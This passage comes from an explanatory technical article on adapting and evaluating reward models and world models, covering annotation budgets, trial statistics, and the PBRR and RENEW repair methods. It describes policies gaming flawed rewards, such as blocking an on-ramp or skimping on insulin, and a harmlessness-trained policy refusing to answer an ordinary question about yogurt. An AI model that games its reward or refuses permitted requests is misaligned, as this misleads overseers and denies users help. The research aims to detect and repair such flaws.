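The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking, so training pushes every real gap above zero. Suppose the reward model gives two comparisons gaps of 2 and 1. If the annotator's stronger preference is the one with the gap of 2, $P$ is 0.49 and the loss, $-\ln P$, is 0.72. If it is the one with the gap of 1, $P$ is 0.22 and the loss is 1.53, even though the model picked both winners correctly. For a group with a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix in comparisons without a strength signal.

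Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and each pair received four annotations. Using agreement among the four annotations raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over standard training, and matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not significant. Response times didn't help. Annotators also had to rate categories and write justifications, which probably obscured any relation between response time and preference strength. This is a reason for caution about Sun and colleagues' approach, which depends on response times.

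ResponseRank reduces the number of pairs needed by 30%, but it requires four judgements for each pair. If standard training needs 1,000 pairs, ResponseRank needs 700 pairs and therefore 2,800 judgements. A developer who already collects several judgements per pair gets this saving at no extra cost, but one who buys a single judgement per pair might do better to spend the extra money on new pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues did not compare buying new pairs with buying more judgements per pair.

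### Many annotators once, or a few repeatedly?

In its simulations, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses a budget of 1,250 judgements to cover either 1,250 items once or 250 items five times. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 73% of the time, and the model initially gives each answer a 50% chance of being better, one judgement provides 0.16 bits about which answer is better. Five judgements on five different pairs provide 0.79 bits in total. Five on the same pair provide 0.55 bits if the developer keeps the vote count, and 0.45 bits if the developer keeps only the majority verdict, even though that verdict is right 87% of the time.

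Asking people to compare new pairs is usually more useful than collecting repeated judgements of the same pair, provided the reward model can generalise from one pair to another. Repeated judgements are useful when the developer needs to know how strong a preference is, or whether a surprising label reflects changed preferences or ordinary disagreement. They don't help when most annotators overlook the same error.

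Developers also have to choose whose judgements to buy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) relied on fewer than 20 trained annotators, who labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over about nine months at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 of the project's curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A small team is easier to train and keep consistent, and it suits ResponseRank, whose groups need many comparisons by the same person. But the reward model then learns the preferences of those few people. When a reward model has to adapt to a new group, such as a hospital's doctors, a few labels from each of many doctors cover more of their disagreements than hundreds of labels from one doctor.

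Training annotators can also remove an error that looks like noise. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied a driving game with a penalty for each move and rewards for coins and for reaching the goal. Two people who want the same things can still disagree about two clips, because one adds up the rewards in each clip and the other judges whether the driver made good decisions. A reward model that assumes everyone adds up rewards will learn the wrong values from the second person, however many labels it gets. When people were taught to judge the way the model assumed, their choices closely matched its assumption. Rewording the question took less effort but had significant effects only in some settings. In a follow-up, people trained in one domain had to use the same method in another, and for one of the ways of judging,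 their choices no longer matched the assumption at all. The researchers suspect that this task was too tiring.

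## Checking the updated model

Well-chosen comparisons make an update cheaper, but the developer still has to find out whether the update worked. Four checks can establish this. The later ones tend to cost more, so it makes sense to run them in order and stop at the first failure:

1. *Accuracy on new data.* The developer measures the updated model's error on recordings or comparisons held back from training. A world model needs whole held-back episodes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a model that memorised one will also predict the next. With three episodes, the developer can train on two, test on the third and rotate. A reward model needs comparisons of the current policy's answers.
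2. *Task success.* The robot attempts the task, or the reward model picks the best of several answers and people judge whether its picks have improved. Accuracy can't replace this check, since one of Suliga and colleagues' adapters reduced prediction error almost as much as the adapter that restored success, but the robot succeeded in only 6% of runs with it.
3. *Performance on the old conditions.* The same group's adapter for a box with a hidden weight lowered success with the ordinary box from 85.3% to 54%.
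4. *Behaviour under optimisation.* A policy trains against the updated model, or a planner searches it, for as long as it will in real use. The developer then judges the result by something other than the model's own score.

How a reward model should perform on the old comparisons depends on the kind of shift. It should remain accurate on them after a policy-induced shift. But if it still agrees with all of them after a preference shift, it hasn't learned the new preference, so the developer has to decide beforehand which old comparisons should still hold. For a hospital, these might be the ones about factual errors but not the ones about tone.

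### What a few dozen trials can establish

With the hidden weight, Suliga and colleagues' robot succeeded in 27 of 30 runs. To find the range of true success rates that fit such a result, engineers often use the Wilson interval, whose formula appears in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

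with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 27 of 30, this is $(0.964 \pm 0.125)/1.128$, or 74% to 97%. The interval narrows slowly as the number of trials grows:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 27 of 30 | 74–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| 270 of 300 | 86–93% |

Thirty trials are enough to establish a large difference. LoRA succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, which gives an interval of 17–48%, far below 74–97%. But training both corrections together led to 24 successes, and the resulting interval of 63–90% overlaps heavily with 74–97%.

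Smaller differences take far more trials to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. By the same calculation, detecting a fall from 85% to 75% on the old task takes about 250 trials of each model, while 30 would usually reveal a fall from 85% to 54%.

*RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes before making claims about a single task, but few laboratories run that many. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a policy that leads by 18 points after 20 trials per policy still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one. Suliga and colleagues needed three episodes to adapt the robot and 30 runs for each test, so even a modest check took ten times as many runs as the adaptation.

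Scoring how far the robot got, instead of recording only success or failure, can save a lot of trials. The same review describes a gap between two policies that took 80 trials to establish with success or failure and 18 with graded scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores with a sequential test, which lets the experimenter look at the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary interval doesn't allow this, because someone who recalculates it after every run and stops at the first good result will accept too many useless updates.

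These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, so a part dropped during one job can spoil the next. Treating each job as a separate trial would make the result look more certain than it is, so it is usually better to count whole runs.

### How many labels a reward-model test needs

For a reward model with accuracy $p$, the number of labelled pairs needed for a margin of error $m$ is roughly

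$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

When accuracy is near 75%, measuring it with a margin of error of 5 points takes 288 pairs, 3 points takes about 800, and 1 point takes 7,200. FLoRA adapted its robots' reward models with 20 to 400 comparisons, so checking a model can easily take more labels than adapting it.

Testing the old and new reward models on the same pairs reduces the number of pairs needed, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 800 pairs, and the new model is right on 62 and the old one on 38. The new model's accuracy is then 3 points higher, with a standard error of 1.25 points, which is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. If each model were tested on its own 800 pairs, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

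The test pairs should be sampled at random from the current policy's answers, even if the developer used active learning to choose the training pairs. Selected pairs may be unusually close or unusually different in quality, so accuracy on them is a poor estimate of accuracy in use. Disagreement between annotators also limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. If two annotators agree on only 75% of pairs, a reward model with 75% accuracy may already be close to the best possible. The developer can estimate this limit by having a second annotator label some of the test pairs.

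### Why accuracy doesn't settle the matter

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but the effect of an error depends on the policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified version of policy gradient, the usual training method. In the simplest case, the push towards an answer equals its current probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the policy's average score. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes therefore has little effect at first.

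Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the average score is 0.2. A mediocre answer has a probability of 30% and a score of 0.5, and an excellent one has a probability of 1% and a score of 1. The push towards each answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average. This is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ for the mediocre answer and $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$ for the excellent one, so training can stall on mediocre answers for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0, the average falls to 0.05. The pushes become −0.015 and 0.0095, and the policy moves towards the excellent answer.

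Training a policy with the updated model and judging the policy's behavior is a more reliable test than measuring the model's accuracy. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. Zhou and Biyik's more accurate reward models didn't produce better policies.

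People are the best judges of a language model's answers, but a second reward model not used in training is cheaper and can expose some flaws. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained mainly for harmlessness refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but a second reward model penalised them. But a second model trained on similar comparisons might share the first one's flaws, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than disagreement.

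World models have the same weakness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that earns a higher return in the real environment. For example, a model might predict returns of 10 and 8 for two policies that really earn 5 and 8. The paper proves that some such pair is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. A planner won't necessarily find the pair, and the paper derives a planning horizon within which a weaker form of exploitation can't occur. Developers therefore can't expect to remove every error, but they can look for the errors that a policy exploits and repair them.

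### PBRR: repairing a reward that a policy has exploited

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces a method for doing this, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It starts from a reward function that a person wrote by hand and adds a learned correction $g$. It also needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

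1. Train a policy to maximise the current reward.
2. Record $k$ trajectories from this policy and $k$ from the reference policy.
3. Collect a comparison for every pair with one trajectory from each, which makes $k^2$ labels.
4. Refit $g$ to all the comparisons so far and add it to the original reward.

If the policy exploits a flaw in the reward, its trajectories will score higher than the reference policy's but look worse to people. Having people compare the two policies' trajectories therefore tests the behaviour that the flawed reward encourages.

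There are two ways to correct a wrongly ranked pair. Suppose the reward gives the exploiting trajectory 10 points and the reference trajectory 6, and a person prefers the reference. The correction could raise the 6 or lower the 10. PBRR favours lowering the 10, through two penalties in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\big] + \lambda \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2\big].$$

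Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $\tau_w$ is the trajectory the person preferred, $\tau_l$ is the other one, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory. If the original reward ranks the two trajectories as the person did, the correction should stay near zero for both. Otherwise, it should stay near zero only for the preferred one. For example, suppose the original reward gives the preferred trajectory 6 and the other 10. Raising the 6 by 6 points adds 36 to the last average for that pair, while lowering the 10 by 6 points adds nothing.

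Raising the reference policy's score would teach the new policy to copy the reference, which may be mediocre. Lowering the exploiting trajectory's score leaves all other rewards unchanged, so the next policy tries something new. If there are 100 possible actions and the flawed reward overrates only the top one, a single comparison can move the policy to the true best action. With random pairs, it would take 50 comparisons on average just to include the overrated action.

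The paper tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with known flaws. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels, with random errors.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the policy learned | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stay at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |
| Motorway traffic | Measures average speed | Block the on-ramp so that other cars can't join | 361 |
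| Insulin dosing | Gives priority to the cost of treatment | Save money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict lockdowns when few people have the disease | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR's policies earned substantially more true reward than any rival method's in three of the tasks. In the traffic task, PBRR only matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. With additional runs, for a total of nine per method, PBRR was significantly better than every rival in at least one round on the other three tasks, and no rival significantly beat it on any task after the first round of labels.

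Comparing against the reference policy was essential. Another method also learned a correction, but it chose pairs by how much several models disagreed about them, mostly from the current policy's trajectories. In the tomato task, all these trajectories went to the sprinkler, so the model only learned from the labels which route there watered more tomatoes. The reference policy doesn't need to be good. An untrained, random one worked about as well because it visited different places. The starting reward must contain some information about the task, and PBRR failed in the tomato task when it started from a random reward.

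The label counts are high for a method meant to save labels, although the 6,241 comparisons in a pandemic round come from only 158 trajectories. A person would also have to judge entire simulated pandemics, which is much harder than comparing two short answers. In the tomato task, raising the label noise slightly did no harm, but doubling it lowered performance. With doubled noise, a pair once labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

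PBRR can also stop too early. If the new policy already beats the reference policy and the reward ranks the two correctly, the comparisons reveal no error, even if a third policy would be better than both. Similarly, the robot at the fork never learned that the other corridor led to the goal. The paper proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, which is a very weak guarantee if the reference policy is random. The proof also assumes error-free labels and comparisons of every possible trajectory.

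A repaired reward that passes a short test can still fail when a policy optimises it for longer. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for more steps than they had used during the repair, performance improved in the pandemic task and held up in the traffic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The researchers recommend training the final policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair.

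### RENEW: comparing imagined transitions

Repairing a world model usually means collecting real transitions where its predictions are wrong, but that can be dangerous, for instance when a car has to come close to crashing. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing people two transitions that the world model has imagined and asking which is physically more plausible. The probability that the model assigns to each transition takes the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula:

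$$P(\text{first is more plausible}) = \sigma(\log p_1 - \log p_2) = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}.$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to an agent stopping at a wall and 0.6 to the agent passing through it. The formula predicts that people will find stopping more plausible only 25% of the time. When a person picks stopping, training raises its probability relative to that of passing through.

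The wording of the question put to annotators matters because an annotator asked to judge success might prefer an impossible route, such as one where the agent walks through a wall and reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven. That preference could make the exploitation worse.

Each of these labels carries little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models from scratch, a million labels gave errors similar to or lower than those from 1,000 ordinary transitions. Collecting transitions is therefore the better choice when a robot can do so safely.

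RENEW reduces the annotation needed by choosing which states to ask about. It trains three copies of the world model and starts more of the imagined transitions in states where the copies disagree. The model generates several candidate transitions from each starting state, the annotator picks a favourite, and RENEW pairs that favourite with each of the others. The table compares this with choosing the starting states uniformly at random. The first two rows and the last four give prediction errors, where lower is better.

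| Task | Labels | Before repair | Uniform | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding tiles, 3 × 3 | 100,000 | 1.320 | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 100,000 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Maze, 10 × 10 (accuracy) | 1,600 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Maze, 20 × 20 (accuracy) | 1,600 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| MountainCar, 2 candidates | 100,000 | 0.0162 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 |
| MountainCar, 8 candidates | 100,000 | 0.0162 | 0.0306 | 0.0164 |
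| Acrobot, 2 candidates | 100,000 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| Acrobot, 8 candidates | 100,000 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 26.3 |

RENEW clearly helped on the small sliding puzzle and on Sokoban, where uniform sampling made the model worse than before. Its lead in the largest maze is within the margin of error.

The last four rows come from two classic control problems, one in which a car has to rock its way up a hill (MountainCar) and one in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing upwards. With two candidates, uniform sampling did better on both. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random starts already cover such small problems well, and that disagreement between the copies is a less reliable sign of error when states are continuous. With eight candidates, RENEW did better, but the models were much worse overall, and that setting uses seven labels on each start, which leaves only 223 training steps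 instead of 1,562. On MountainCar, RENEW did better than uniform sampling only by leaving the error where it started.

All of RENEW's labels came from a program that knew the true next state. Human labelers would notice an agent passing through a wall but probably not a pendulum that swings slightly too fast. The tests measured prediction error and disagreement between copies of the model, but not whether a planner could still exploit the repaired model, which is the most important check for this method.

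### Policies that overfit a world model

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trained policies inside a world model and then tested them on a real robot. The team let a robot arm play with objects on its own for 30 hours, partly overnight, and fine-tuned a video world model on the recordings. They then compared predicted and real success rates for 18 policies, running 50 trials of each policy in the model and 20 on the robot. The correlation was 0.88. Models trained on human-collected recordings did worse, and their most common mistake was predicting success where the real robot failed.

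Fine-tuning policies in the play-trained world model raised their real success rates by up to 65%. However, prolonged fine-tuning could make policies overfit to the model. Their results in the model kept improving while their real success rates fell, because small errors in depth or contact had changed which attempts succeeded in the model. Yin and colleagues recommend using real trials to decide when to stop early, or penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point.

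Exploitation was not always harmful. Some policies trained in the weaker models learned nonsensical actions that scored well in imagination, but these policies often still worked on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suspect that the states in which those actions scored well never occurred in reality. A suspicious imagined score is therefore a reason to run real trials, but it does not prove that the policy has failed.

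*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for imagined successes. Its three levels check whether objects behave physically, whether the video follows the commanded action, and whether the model predicts failure when an action should fail. For the last level, the benchmark alters a successful action so that it should fail, for example by weakening the grip, opening the gripper too early or overshooting the object. Automated judges, which agreed with people more than 85% of the time, scored 12 model configurations.

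Further training can improve a world model's predictions for ordinary actions while making it worse at predicting failure. After training on successful recordings of a humanoid robot, the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo completed 92% of ordinary tasks in its predictions, up from 14%. But it correctly predicted failure for only 23.1% of spoiled actions, down from 48.7%. The 14-billion-parameter version improved from 18% to 92% on ordinary tasks and stayed at 12.8% on spoiled actions. These percentages suggest that each model was tested on about 39 spoiled actions, so the smaller version's decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

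A developer needs both scores because a world model that always predicted failure would score perfectly on spoiled actions. Yang and colleagues expect the fix to require training data that include failures, which fits the results of SimDist and Ctrl-World. A robot that fails after a shift produces such data anyway, so developers should keep it.

### When to stop, roll back or collect more data

A developer should set the conditions for keeping an update before testing it. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep testing versions until one looks good. Suppose five saved versions of a policy all have a true success rate of 70%, and the developer tests each with 20 real trials. The best of the five will score about 82% on average, just by luck. Early stopping based on real trials is still sensible, but the developer should test the chosen version again on new trials.

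A model that updates itself during use needs continuous monitoring. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm that compares the updated model's average error with the original model's error under the original conditions. It fires only when the lower confidence limit of the current error exceeds the upper limit of the original error. Suppose the upper limit for the original error is 0.12. A current error of 0.15 with a lower limit of 0.11 would not trigger the alarm, but it would fire if more data raised the lower limit to 0.13. The limits stay valid however often the operator checks them, so the chance of ever getting a false alarm can stay below, say, 5%. The guarantee assumes independent observations, so for a robot it would be safer to use one average error per episode than the error from every frame. The alarm would also miss a planner stuck on a bad route if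 the model predicts that route perfectly, so task success needs monitoring too.

An operator can roll back a world model by removing the adapter or restoring the old weights. Rolling back a reward model starts the same way, but if a policy has already trained on the faulty scores, the developer also has to return to a policy saved before the update. The new recordings and comparisons usually remain valid and can go into the next attempt.

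Collecting more data helps with some failures but not others. If the model fits its few training episodes well but does badly on held-back ones, it has overfitted, and the developer can train for fewer steps or record more episodes. If the test results are too uncertain to show whether the model passes, the developer needs more test trials rather than more training data. If the model fails only when a policy or planner is optimised against it, the most useful new data come from the policy or planner that exploited it, labelled alongside the behaviour of an older policy, as in PBRR. If task success hasn't changed after several rounds of such data, the problem is probably in a component that the update doesn't change, such as a frozen encoder or value function.
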